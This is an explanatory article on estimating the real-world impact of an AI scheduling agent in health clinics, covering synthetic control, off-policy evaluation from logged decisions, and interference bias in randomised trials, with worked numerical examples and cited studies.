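When nobody knows which donors are exposed, an analyst may be able to detect them from the data. *Spillover Detection for Donor Selection in Synthetic Control Models* (2024) gives conditions under which an analyst can predict a donor's later values from data before the launch. If region A's earlier data predict 19 admissions and it has 20.5, the agent may have affected it. The paper also bounds the bias from keeping a bad donor or dropping a good one. For the clinics, however, the analyst would have to predict each donor two years ahead. If that were easy, the same kind of prediction for the agent's own region would be a good baseline without any donors.

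### When units choose for themselves

Sometimes there are no suitable donors even without spillovers. If clinics decide for themselves whether to use the agent, those with spare nurses may all sign up while the short-staffed ones all decline. No mix of short-staffed clinics will then behave like a well-staffed one. *Incentive-Aware Synthetic Control* (Ngo, Harris and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a streaming service whose heavy viewers buy a yearly subscription while light viewers keep paying as they go. The light viewers' habits can't show how much the heavy viewers would have watched without a subscription.

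More data does not solve this problem. In the proof, the outcomes of the two groups alternate before the treatment, one going 0, 1, 0, 1 and the other 1, 0, 1, 0. Afterwards the untreated group stays at 1. Without the treatment, the treated group would have had some value H between −c and c, and the records do not depend on H. Any estimate is therefore wrong by at least c/2 on average, no matter how many donors there are or how long the record is.

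One remedy is to persuade some units to choose differently. The operator first observes the results without giving advice, then makes recommendations in batches. In each batch, it recommends that one randomly chosen unit go without the treatment and gives the others its honest best estimate of what suits them. A clinic told to go without the agent can't tell whether it was chosen at random or given honest advice. If the batches are large enough, the advice is probably honest and the clinic does best to follow it. Eventually enough well-staffed clinics go without the agent to serve as donors for the others.

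Ngo and colleagues simulated 500 units that arrived one at a time, with 100 periods of data before the choice and 100 after. Their method estimated the missing outcomes much more accurately than synthetic control without the recommendations. The error grew when units had stronger preferences or when more of them ignored the recommendations. They also developed a test for missing donors that uses the earlier part of a unit's past to predict the later part. The test detected missing donors in 478 of 500 simulated datasets that had the problem and raised a false alarm in 25 of 500 that did not. The data all came from a factor model like the one the method assumes, so real clinics could be harder to predict.

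The randomly chosen clinics amount to a small holdout group that joins voluntarily. They know how the scheme works and can expect to gain on average from following its advice, but some will go without an agent that would have helped their patients. The scheme is also slow, because the health service would need two years of results from the first clinics before it could recommend anything, and another two years to see what happened at the clinics it persuaded to wait.

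## Evaluating the agent from logged decisions (off-policy evaluation)

Once the agent serves every region, the health service has no untreated donor regions to build a baseline from. It still has the agent's records, which show what the agent did for each patient and what happened next. Off-policy evaluation uses such records to estimate what would have happened to the same patients under a different policy. A policy is a rule that sets the probability of each action in each situation. Here the agent is the logging policy, the one that produced the records. The policy being evaluated can be the scheduler that the agent replaced, a rule that never calls anyone, or a new version of the agent that is not yet in use.

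### Importance sampling

Suppose the agent decides once for each of 3,000 patients whether to call. It calls with probability 0.8, while the old scheduler would have called with probability 0.2.

| | Patients | Admissions | Weight | Weighted admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called | 2,400 | 392 | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 | 98 |
| Not called | 600 | 118 | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 | 472 |
| Total | 3,000 | 510 | | 570 |

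The agent's patients had 510 admissions, or 17 per 100. The agent called 2,400 patients and the old scheduler would have called 600, so each called patient counts as a quarter of a patient and each uncalled patient counts as four. The weighted total is 570 admissions, or 19 per 100, so the agent avoided 2 admissions per 100 patients.

This is importance sampling. Write π_b(a) for the probability that the logging policy takes action a, and π_e(a) for the probability under the policy being evaluated. Then:

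Σₐ π_e(a) E[Y | a] = Σₐ π_b(a) × [π_e(a) / π_b(a)] × E[Y | a]

The left side is the old scheduler's average outcome, which nobody observed. Multiplying and dividing by π_b turns it into an average over the agent's records, with each outcome weighted by w = π_e(a) / π_b(a).

The method needs overlap, meaning that for each kind of patient, the agent must sometimes take every action the other policy might take. If the agent always calls frail patients, the analyst can't learn from its records how they do without a call, however many records there are. The analyst has to know how likely the agent was to choose each action. The agent's decisions also must not depend on anything that affects admissions but is missing from the records.

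A model of admissions can make the estimate more precise. The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors:

estimate = average of { Σₐ π_e(a) q(x, a) + w × [Y − q(x, A)] }

Here q(x, a) is the predicted number of admissions for a patient with characteristics x after action a, and A is the action the agent took. Suppose a poor model doesn't account for the calls and predicts 17 admissions per 100 for everyone. Called patients had 16 fewer admissions than predicted, and uncalled patients had 16 more. The weighted correction is −16 × 0.25 + 16 × 4 = 60 admissions, or 2 per 100, which raises the estimate from 17 to the correct 19. If the model is right and the weights are wrong, the model's errors average zero for each action and the estimate is again 19. The estimator therefore needs only either the model or the weights to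 be right, but if both are wrong, the estimate may be wrong too.

### Twenty-four decisions in a row

A scheduling agent decides about each patient every month, not once. The probability of a patient's two-year record is the product of the agent's 24 decision probabilities and the probabilities of the patient's responses. Those responses have the same probabilities under either policy, given the same history and actions, so they cancel out of the ratio:

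w = Πₜ π_e(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

The state sₜ is what the policy knows about the patient in month t. Each month's decision multiplies the weight by either 0.25 or 4. The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight for a single decision is 0.8 × 0.25² + 0.2 × 4² = 3.25. Over 24 independent decisions, the average squared weight is 3.25²⁴, or about 1.9 × 10¹².

Analysts measure the damage with the effective sample size:

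effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w² ≈ n / (average squared weight)

By this approximation, the effective sample size falls from 3,000 patients to 923 after one decision, 87 after three and 2.5 after six. After 24, it is practically zero. The old scheduler would have called a typical patient about five times in two years. The agent calls only about one patient in 1.3 billion that rarely, so the records almost certainly contain nobody with a typical old-scheduler history. If the service trusts a three-month surrogate, using it as the outcome would cut the number of decisions from 24 to three.

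In most datasets nearly all the importance weights are tiny, so the estimated baseline will usually be close to zero admissions rather than scattered around the right value. The agent would then appear to have caused nearly all of its patients' 17 admissions per 100. Importance sampling is correct on average only because a very small fraction of datasets contain an enormous weight.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This introduces some bias but keeps the estimate within the range of observed outcomes. With 24 decisions, though, the estimate may depend almost entirely on the outcomes of one or two patients.

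The per-decision estimator discards weights that have no bearing on an outcome. An admission in March can't depend on whether the agent calls in April, so the analyst weights it only by the decisions up to March:

estimate = Σₜ average of (w₁ × w₂ × … × wₜ × rₜ)

Here wₜ is the ratio for month t alone and rₜ is the number of admissions that month. The estimator needs dated outcomes. It helps with admissions in the first few months, but those in month 24 are still multiplied by all 24 ratios. It doesn't help when the only outcome is whether the patient is alive at the end.

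The doubly robust estimator for sequences works backwards from the last month:

Vₜ = v(sₜ) + wₜ × [rₜ + Vₜ₊₁ − q(sₜ, aₜ)]

Now q(sₜ, aₜ) predicts all admissions from month t onwards if the old scheduler takes over after action aₜ, and v(sₜ) is the average of q over the old scheduler's choices. If the model is accurate, the weights multiply only small errors. But an error in predicting month 24 is still multiplied by all 24 ratios, so the problem returns if the model is inaccurate.

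### Avoiding the product of weights

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) gave this problem its name, and researchers have two main ways round it.

Fitted Q-evaluation dispenses with weights and relies on predictions alone.

1. For the last month, fit a model that predicts admissions from each patient's state and whether the agent called.
2. Average the two predictions for each state using the old scheduler's probabilities, 0.2 for a call and 0.8 for no call. This gives the expected admissions from that state if the old scheduler were in charge.
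3. Go back one month and fit a model that predicts that month's admissions plus the expected admissions from the state that followed.
4. Repeat until the first month. The average prediction for the patients' starting states is the baseline.

Each model is trained on the next month's predictions, so errors can build up over the 24 rounds. The models must also predict well for combinations of states and actions that the agent rarely produced.

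*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* introduced the other approach, which weights single months instead of whole histories. The analyst estimates how often each combination of state and action would occur under each policy, and uses the ratio as the weight. For example, if patients are unwell in 20% of months under the agent and would be unwell in 30% under the old scheduler, each unwell month gets a weight of 1.5, before adjusting for how often each policy would take the logged action in that state.

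| Share of patient-months | Agent | Old scheduler | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwell, called | 16% | 6% | 0.375 |
| Unwell, not called | 4% | 24% | 6 |
| Stable, called | 64% | 14% | 0.22 |
| Stable, not called | 16% | 56% | 3.5 |

The average squared weight is about 3.5, and it doesn't compound as months are added. The 30% is hard to estimate because nobody observed these patients under the old scheduler. The analyst has to infer it from how often the agent's patients became unwell after months with a call and after months without one.

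Yin and Wang (2020) showed in *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning* that, with finite numbers of states and actions, the mean squared error of an estimator of this kind grows with the square of the number of decisions, whereas the error of ordinary importance sampling grows exponentially. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) adds a prediction model to the ratios, which reduces the bias if either the model or the ratios are accurate.

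Like Tran and colleagues' method for continuing treatments, both approaches make the Markov assumption that the recorded state contains everything relevant to the future. If patients stop answering the phone after ten calls in a row, "unwell" is not a sufficient state, because the effect of a call also depends on how many came before it. Adding the number of recent calls to the state would fix this but divide the data among many more states. Slow outcomes make the problem worse, since an action from a year ago may still matter.

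The visitation-ratio example also assumes that the link between states, actions and outcomes doesn't change over time. *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) shows that, under this assumption, even one long record can be enough to evaluate a policy very different from the logging policy. Without it, evaluation over long periods is feasible only for policies close to the logging policy.

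### The AI Clinician

The best-known dispute over these methods concerns sepsis, a severe infection that causes organs to fail. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system trained to recommend doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. Every four hours, the system chose one of 25 dose combinations. It was trained on data from 17,083 intensive-care admissions, with 90-day survival as the outcome.

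The researchers tested the system on records of 79,073 other admissions at 128 hospitals, where the outcome was survival to discharge. They used weighted importance sampling on a scale where 100 means survival and −100 means death. The median estimate was 84.5 for the system's policy and 56.9 for the clinicians' decisions. Mortality was also lowest among patients who had received doses close to those the system recommended.

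*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) had warned about such estimates a few months earlier, and three of its co-authors also co-wrote the AI Clinician paper. Gottesman and colleagues trained a similar policy on data from the same source as the AI Clinician's. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received the policy's recommended treatment at every step. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common action matched the full treatment of only 167 patients.

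The estimates had other warning signs. A policy of never giving either treatment appeared to beat all the others, because the only patients who matched it were those well enough to need no treatment. A purely model-based estimate put the learned policy's value at about 70, even though the value would be 50 if every patient survived. Gottesman and colleagues also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones, even when the recommendations were random. This weakens the second piece of evidence for the AI Clinician, because sicker patients get higher doses and die more often whatever a policy recommends.

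Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician in 2019, pointing out that a no-drug policy often scored higher than the clinicians. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the no-drug estimate counts only the healthiest patients. They argued that their own policy did not share this bias because it recommended more vasopressors than clinicians gave. They added that clinicians had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the model's 750 patient states.

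The reply explains the no-drug result but doesn't show that clinicians' decisions overlapped enough with the system's recommendations. Overlap at each step is weak evidence of overlap across a whole stay. Even if clinicians took the recommended action half of the time, only one patient in 8,192 would match it on 13 decisions in a row. Recommending more drugs also doesn't show that the matching patients are typical. The researchers did say the system was "nowhere near ready" for clinical use, and in their original paper they called for trials with patients.

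### Sepsis research since then

Later studies report the effective sample size more openly, but it is often still tiny. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, a study of a sedative in intensive care, had effective sample sizes of 3 out of 2,531 patients and 8 out of 274. It reports that these are too small to evaluate its policy with reasonable certainty.

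*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) divided the same patients' stays into steps of one, two, four or eight hours to test how the number of decisions affects off-policy estimates. On the validation data, the effective sample size reached more than 350 with eight-hour steps but only about 80 with one-hour steps. Estimated values were close to 100, the maximum, when the effective sample size was small, and fell as it grew. An analyst who picks the policy with the highest estimated value will therefore tend to pick one whose estimate is among the least reliable.

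To limit this, Sun and Tang set a minimum effective sample size before choosing a policy and used fitted Q-evaluation as a cross-check. They also softened the policies, so that each followed its own recommendation 90% of the time and imitated clinicians otherwise. This increases overlap, but the estimate then applies to the softened policy, not the original. With one-hour steps in training and testing, the selected policy scored 95.8, with a confidence interval from 93.5 to 97.9. The clinicians scored 94.1, which is inside that interval. The same policy scored 94.4 under fitted Q-evaluation.

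All of these studies have to estimate how likely clinicians were to give each dose, because hospital records show only the dose they gave. Errors in those estimates make the weights wrong too. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* also warns that doctors' judgement and earlier treatment may be missing from the data, and that the Markov assumption probably doesn't fully hold in intensive care.

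### Logs from language-model agents

An agent built on a language model should have an advantage over doctors here, because software can record the probability of each action when the agent takes it, but in practice those probabilities are often missing or unusable.

Free text makes the weights extreme even when two agents do nearly the same thing. Suppose two agents would send a patient the same advice, but each of the 50 words in the logged message is 20% less likely under the second agent. The weight for that message is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared agents on tasks such as online shopping and answering questions, and the likelihood ratios for whole tasks ranged over roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

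Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested importance sampling on single responses to 4,961 prompts. They compared a logging model with four alternatives. One alternative was the same model with the same instructions, so its effective sample size should have been close to 100% of the data, but it was only 26%. They suspect errors in the probabilities, which they had to calculate afterwards by feeding the finished responses back through the models. The effective sample size for each of the other three alternatives was below 1%.

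They then smoothed the weights, which raised the effective sample size above 80%. The estimates still ranked only 47% of model pairs correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Smoothing makes the weights more equal but can't add responses that the logging model never wrote. A high effective sample size is therefore reassuring only if the analyst hasn't raised it by altering the weights.

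Landesberg and Narayan got much better results, ordering 94% of pairs correctly, when they generated new responses from each model and scored them with a cheap automated judge calibrated against a more expensive one. Adding the logged data through a doubly robust estimator did not improve the results. A health service could generate new messages in the same way, but it could not generate the patients' reactions over the next two years.

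Liu and colleagues instead trained a simulator on the logs and let the new agent act in it. Its estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with the agents' real performance, compared with 0.48 for weighted importance sampling, 0.10 for fitted Q-evaluation and −0.15 for the doubly robust estimator. Most of these comparisons had only five data points, and the agents were mainly versions of the same few models with different amounts of random behaviour added. The correlations also measure only ranking. A simulator could rank every agent correctly and still estimate admissions under the old scheduler at 25 instead of 19, which would make its baseline useless for measuring impact.

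Some logs contain no probabilities. Liu and colleagues note that companies may offer a model only through a closed interface or delete old versions. An operator can also set a model to choose its most likely output every time. If such an agent always calls patients who missed an appointment, there is no overlap for those patients, and recording the probability of 1 doesn't help.

The service could make the final choice outside the language model. The model would recommend a call or no call, and the service would use a random number generator to follow the recommendation 90% of the time. The log would then contain a known probability for a simple action, and Landesberg and Narayan think logged data may remain usable for choices of this kind. But treating "call" as one action assumes that what the agent says on the phone doesn't matter, or that it would say the same things under both policies.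 Randomising also doesn't solve the problem of 24 decisions in a row.

Omitting tool calls from the log can bias the estimate even when the weights look reasonable. A tool call is a request the agent sends to other software, such as a pharmacy record lookup. Suppose half of the patients have missed a prescription and have 25 admissions per 100, the rest have 13, and phone calls don't affect either rate. The agent looks up the prescriptions and phones 95% of the first group and 65% of the second. If the log omits the lookup, the analyst sees only that the agent phones 80% of patients. Weights of 0.25 for patients who were phoned and 4 for the others then produce an estimate of 15.6 admissions per 100 under the old scheduler, when the true rate is 19. The agent therefore appears to cause 3.4 extra admissions per 100 patients when it has no effect.

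An unrecorded action causes a different error. If the agent also orders a repeat prescription during some calls and the log omits it, the benefit of the tablets looks like a benefit of the phone call. The estimate for the old scheduler then includes the benefit of prescriptions that the scheduler would never have ordered.

### Filling the gaps with trials

Collecting more logs from the same agent can't fill gaps that its own choices created. In *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, Li, Bi and Ding (2026) propose running a limited number of new trials aimed at situations that the policy under evaluation would often meet but the logs rarely contain. This method improved estimates in two simulated environments and in a case study based on driving records, but they did not test it on language-model agents.

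For the clinics, the simplest version would return a random 10% of patients to the old scheduler. If the analyst pools their two-year histories with those of the agent's patients and calculates weights against the mixture, no weight can exceed 10, however many decisions each history contains. This removes the horizon problem by creating a holdout group, so the service again has to wait two years for the outcome.

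### The world that the logs describe

Reweighting corrects for differences between two policies' choices, but not for changes in how patients respond. Suppose a new drug arrives after the logs end and lowers admissions to 16 per 100 for called patients and 17 for uncalled ones. The logs still show an advantage of 2 per 100 for the agent over the old scheduler, but under the new conditions the agent's patients would have 16.2 admissions per 100 and the old scheduler's 16.8, an advantage of only 0.6. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, warns that such evaluations may not carry over to other hospitals or to changing medical practice. The agent's own earlier actions may also have caused the change in conditions.

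Even for the period the logs cover, an estimate is wrong if the agent's calls took nurses' time that the uncalled patients needed. Nurses would have had more time for those patients under the old scheduler, so the baseline of 19 would be too high, and so would the agent's measured impact.

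## When the agent's actions affect the comparison group

Random assignment makes the agent's patients and the holdout similar at the start of a trial, but it doesn't stop the agent from affecting the holdout afterwards. Suppose the agent serves a random half of the clinics and books nurses who also work at the other half. The served clinics have 17 admissions per 100 patients instead of 19, and the nurse shortage raises the holdout from 19 to 20.5. Comparing the two groups then gives a reduction of 3.5 admissions per 100 patients when the agent's effect on the served clinics was a reduction of 2, which is the same error as in the difference-in-differences example.

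measured impact = 20.5 − 17 = (19 − 17) + (20.5 − 19) = 2 + 1.5 = 3.5

The subtraction again counts the harm as a benefit, and the average gain across all patients is only 0.25. A larger trial would make the estimate of 3.5 more precise but no closer to 2 or 0.25.

### Why none of these figures is the full-deployment effect

In the trial, the agent's patients benefit partly from nurses who would otherwise have cared for holdout patients. Once the agent serves everyone, there is no holdout group to take nurses from. The full-deployment effect therefore depends on admissions when every clinic has the agent, which the trial doesn't measure.

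A simple model shows how far apart the figures can be. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, use this one for sellers in an online market:

Yᵢ = α + βZᵢ + γρᵢ + εᵢ

Y is admissions per 100 patients at clinic i, Z is 1 if the agent serves that clinic and 0 if not, and ε is noise. Among clinics that draw on the same nurses, ρ is the share that the agent serves. Suppose α is 19, β is −3.5 and γ is 3. The nurse shortage then grows in proportion to ρ, and it affects the agent's own patients too.

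| Share of clinics served | Admissions, served | Admissions, not served | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | | 19 | 19 |
| 25% | 16.25 | 19.75 | 18.875 |
| 50% | 17 | 20.5 | 18.75 |
| 75% | 17.75 | 21.25 | 18.625 |
| 100% | 18.5 | | 18.5 |

The full-deployment effect is 19 − 18.5 = 0.5 admissions avoided. But the gap between served and unserved clinics is 3.5 in every row that has both, because the shortage raises both figures equally. A smaller trial would have the same problem. In a pilot covering 1% of the clinics, the agent would hardly affect the holdout, which would have 19.03 admissions, but the measured gap would still be 3.5, seven times the full-deployment effect.

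A real shortage may not grow in proportion. An agent that controls every nurse's schedule might waste less travel time, which would make the full-deployment effect larger than 0.5. If overworked nurses start to quit, the effect could be negative. A trial at one share can't distinguish between these cases.

### Which way the bias runs

When the agent is beneficial, any harm it does to the comparison group inflates its measured impact, and any help it gives that group hides part of the benefit.

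| Channel | Example | Measured benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Shared staff or stock | The agent books nurses whom holdout patients need | Too high |
| Shared capacity that the agent frees | Fewer admissions leave hospital doctors more time for holdout patients | Too low |
| Competition for customers | A shop's agent wins orders that would have gone to shops without one | Too high |
| Social contact | Patients pass the agent's advice on to friends in the holdout | Too low |
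| Prices | The agent bids up the hourly rate for temporary nurses, so other clinics can afford fewer | Too high |

Social contact between patients can hide most of an agent's benefit. If advice passed between friends lowers holdout admissions from 19 to 17.5 per 100 patients, the measured impact is only 0.5 per 100, although the agent prevents 2 admissions per 100 among its own patients and 1.5 per 100 in the holdout. Several channels can also operate at once. If a nurse shortage adds 1.5 admissions and shared advice removes 1.5, the holdout would stay at 19, and an analyst who saw no change might wrongly conclude that there was no interference. A comparison group that is a learning system can also pick up the agent's behaviour through its training data.

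When a treatment is harmful, competition makes the estimated harm too large. If a platform charges some sellers a higher fee and their customers move to other sellers, the comparison group gains sales and the fee looks more damaging than it is.

When a trial changes prices, its effect on the comparison group can even reverse the sign of the estimate. Suppose each of a shop's products sells 100 units at $10. Raising every price to $11 would cut sales to 95 units, so revenue per product would rise from $1,000 to $1,045. In a trial that raises half of the prices, many customers switch to the cheaper half. The more expensive products sell 80 units and bring in $880 each, while the others sell 112 and bring in $1,120. The price rise appears to lose $240 per product, but raising every price would gain $45. Dhaouadi, Johari and colleagues (2023), in *Price Experimentation*, derive the conditions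 for such reversals from price elasticities, which measure how strongly sales respond to prices. They warn that a firm following the experiment could move its prices in the wrong direction and lose profit. A pricing agent that learns from its own randomised tests could make this mistake repeatedly.

### Job counselling in France

Some of the best field evidence concerns people competing for jobs. The French government paid private agencies to counsel graduates under 30 who had been out of work for about six months or more. An ordinary trial would offer counselling to a random half of the graduates in each town, but they might then take jobs that the other half would have got.

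Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, therefore randomised in two stages. They first randomly assigned each of 235 local areas a share of eligible job seekers to be offered counselling (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%). They then randomly chose which job seekers in each area would receive an offer. Comparing job seekers without an offer in areas where only some received one with those in the 0% areas shows how much the programme displaced others. Comparing the 100% areas with the 0% areas shows the effect of offering counselling to everyone eligible. A health service using this design could estimate every row of the clinic table.

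The main analysis covers 11,806 people who did not report having a job at assignment. Eight months later, people with an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than people in the same areas without an offer. But the people without an offer in those areas were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than people in the 0% areas. The offer's net benefit to those who received it was therefore about 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

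Fewer than half of the people offered counselling took it up. The rest got no extra help and faced stronger competition, which is why the offer had so little effect on average even though participants gained an estimated 3.6 points. Patients on the agent's list who never answer the phone would be in the same position if the agent's calls left the region short of nurses.

Crépon and colleagues roughly estimated that, for every 1,000 participants, 36 found a stable job because of the programme, while 48 of the approximately 2,300 non-participants in the same regions missed out on one. Without the 0% areas, the researchers would have reported 57 extra jobs and no losses. All of the gains had disappeared after 12 months.

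The net loss of 12 jobs is very uncertain, and Crépon and colleagues say it should not be taken too seriously. The 2.1-point displacement was significant only at the 10% level. They could not fully explain why displacement appeared among men but not women, nor could they show that it grew with the share of people offered counselling. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers on average, so raising the share offered counselling from 25% to 75% increased the treated share of young job seekers by only 9.5 percentage points. With 235 areas split among five shares, there was too little data to detect the effect of such a small change.

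The pattern across areas is more persuasive. Displacement reached 7.7 points in areas with high unemployment among people who entered the programme as the 2008 recession began, but elsewhere it was not significantly different from zero. We would expect this if a shortage of jobs is the cause. Earlier studies of a British youth programme and an online job market found little displacement, so it isn't inevitable. A scheduling agent would probably do most harm to its comparison group where nurses are scarcest, and the harm may shrink if the service can hire more nurses within two years.

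### Auctions and holiday rentals

Online marketplaces have a similar problem because buyers compete for the same items and sellers for the same buyers. Suppose an email prompts a customer to bid in an online auction, and she wins an item that a customer who didn't get the email would have bought. The email group has one more purchase and the comparison group one fewer, so the test measures a gain of two purchases, even though the site sold nothing extra. A standard test assumes that customers behave independently of each other, and eBay's *The Design of A/B Tests in an Online Marketplace* acknowledges that eBay's customers don't always do so.

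Blake and Coey studied an email marketing experiment on eBay in 2014. Holtz and colleagues summarise this and a later study of online marketplaces as showing that ignoring interference can overstate an effect by up to 100%. An auction is an extreme case because each item has only one winner.

Holtz and colleagues measured the bias on the rental site Airbnb by running two kinds of experiment side by side for six days in March 2019. Some listings carried a higher guest fee and others a lower one. The researchers had first sorted 2.6 million listings into clusters that people tended to view in the same search. In a random quarter of the clusters, they randomly assigned a fee to each listing separately. In the rest, they randomly assigned one fee to each whole cluster.

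Holtz and colleagues estimated that the higher fee reduced bookings by 0.345 per listing when they randomized fees by listing, and by 0.277 when they randomized by cluster. The difference is about 20% of the larger figure, with a 95% interval from roughly 11% to 29%. They think it arose because guests who saw both kinds of listing together switched to the cheaper ones. Hosts copying one another is a less likely explanation, since only about a fifth of them had looked at a local competitor's page in the previous month.

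The 20% is a lower bound on the bias because guests also compare listings in different clusters. The bias was 29% in places with few searches per available night and 12% in places with many, though the difference was not statistically significant. A difference in this direction makes sense if listings in busy places fill up regardless of price.

### Randomising whole clusters

The Airbnb study shows the usual remedy, which here would mean giving the agent to all the clinics that share a pool of nurses or to none of them. A shortage then stays within one group. The difference in outcomes between pools with and without the agent estimates the effect of full deployment, provided that nurses rarely work outside their own pool.

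Holtz and colleagues prove that, in their linear model, clustering never increases the bias if all direct effects have the same sign and all spillovers have the same sign. But poorly chosen clusters may barely reduce it. Holtz and colleagues judge a set of clusters by how much interference remains between units in different clusters. A health service could approximate this from its staff records by counting the nurses who work in more than one cluster.

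The cost is precision. Patients in the same clinic resemble one another and share the same doctors and flu outbreaks, so each extra patient from that clinic adds less information. The required sample grows by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of patients per cluster and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two patients in the same cluster. With 500 patients per clinic and r = 0.01, the factor is about 6. To detect an effect of 2 admissions, the service would then need about 42,000 patients per group, or 85 clinics, instead of 7,060 patients. To detect the full-deployment effect of 0.5, it would need 16 times as many, or more than 1,300 clinics per group. Using whole nurse pools as clusters would make m even larger.

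On Airbnb, an experiment that randomized clusters of listings used three times as many listings as one that randomized them individually, and was about as precise. An operator with a fixed number of listings therefore has to give up precision to estimate the right quantity. Individual randomization estimates the wrong quantity, but its narrow confidence interval makes the result easy to mistake for good evidence.

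### Dividing both sides of a market

Two-sided randomisation assigns buyers and sellers separately. In the clinics, the service would randomise both patients and nurses, and the agent could schedule a visit only if both the patient and the nurse were assigned to it. If holdout patients get fewer visits from the agent's nurses than from other nurses, the agent is probably taking up those nurses' time. Holtz and colleagues cite work showing that this design can reduce bias without much loss of precision.

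The design requires a treatment that the operator can apply to a single pair. Scheduling one nurse's visit to one patient qualifies, but a new search ranking doesn't, because an operator can't give it to a buyer for only half of the sellers. A slow outcome can also be hard to attribute to a single pair. A booking belongs to one buyer and one seller, but a hospital admission belongs to a patient who may have seen six nurses, only some of whom the agent scheduled. The service could therefore learn how the agent redistributes visits without learning how many admissions follow.

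A stricter version divides the market into two separate submarkets. The agent's patients see only the agent's nurses, and the holdout patients see only the rest. Neither group can then take nurses from the other, but each patient has fewer nurses to choose from. If only two nurses in the region speak a patient's language, both may be in the other submarket.

In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues at Snap (2026) measured the effect of this isolation on a large short-video platform. Every group had the same recommendation policy, so any difference had to come from the isolation. Viewers who could see new content from 10% of creators spent 12.3% less time on that content and finished 19% fewer stories than viewers who could see it from 70%. In a smaller cell with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, viewing time was 29.8% lower. Effects on the whole feed, which also includes established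 content, were about a tenth as large.

Their explanation is that a recommender picks the best match it can find, and the best of a small pool is usually worse than the best of a large one. If exceptionally good matches are common enough (a heavy-tailed distribution), the loss when a fraction p of the pool remains is approximately:

loss = 1 − p^(1/a)

where a is a constant that the researchers estimate from data. The size of the full pool doesn't appear in the formula, so a bigger platform wouldn't escape the cost. For viewing time, a is about 14.9, and keeping the loss below 5% requires 47% of all creators and viewers in each group. For story completions, a is about 9.2, and each group would need 62%, which is impossible with two separate groups.

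Shen and colleagues could not establish that the distribution is heavy-tailed, and for the 2% cell the formula predicted a smaller loss than they observed. The loss also mostly cancels out when both groups are equally isolated, but the effect is still measured in a poorer market than the one the operator will launch in. People may also adapt to that market. Creators in the isolated cells received less viewing time and posted 2.4% to 3.6% less. In a two-year trial, nurses who keep getting badly matched patients would have plenty of time to change jobs.

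### Switching the agent on and off

In a switchback experiment, the operator turns the agent on for everyone in some randomly chosen periods and off for everyone in the others, then compares the two. Because everyone is treated while the agent is on, there is no untreated group for it to harm. If an outcome responds and settles within one period, such as how long patients wait for a nurse to call back, the comparison gives the effect of full deployment.

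Slow outcomes don't settle before the service next switches the agent on or off. Suppose each month of calls lowers admissions by the same small amount in that month and each of the following eleven, and the service alternates months with and without the agent. Any 12 consecutive months contain exactly six with the agent, so admissions are equally low in both kinds of month, and the estimated effect is zero however well the calls work. Random switching would avoid this exact cancellation, but most of the effect of each month's calls would still fall in later months.

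Outcomes that take even a few days can be too slow for switchbacks. Holtz and colleagues consider switchbacks hard to use on Airbnb because guests often return several times over days or weeks before booking. If the clinics used two-year periods and ignored the first year of each to let earlier effects fade, ten periods would take 20 years. The service could finish sooner by switching many regions in parallel, but the regions would need separate nurse pools, and assigning each region once would be simpler. Switchbacks are still useful for measuring the nurse shortage itself, since visits to unserved patients respond within days.

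### Platforms where some users are AI agents

These designs all assume the operator knows which units it cares about. On a booking site, some accounts may belong to patients and others to AI assistants, and both compete for the same appointments. An average over all accounts then mixes the effect on people with the effect on software.

*Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems* (Overman, Shirani and Bayati, 2026) proposes a way to estimate the full-deployment effect on humans alone. The operator only has to know how likely each account is to be human, for example from a classifier. Suppose a reminder directly raises attendance by 2 appointments per 100 human accounts and has no effect on AI accounts. The direct effect per 100 accounts is then 1.6 in a group whose average chance of being human is 80%, and 0.8 in a group where it is 40%. Extending a line through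 these two points to 100% gives the correct effect of 2.

To include spillovers, the researchers also compare groups with different amounts of treatment over time. They fit an equation in which each group's average outcome depends on its own treatment, the share of the whole population treated, and everyone's previous outcomes. They then run the equation forward twice, once with everybody treated and once with nobody treated, and take the difference in outcomes for human accounts. The operator doesn't need to know who interacts with whom.

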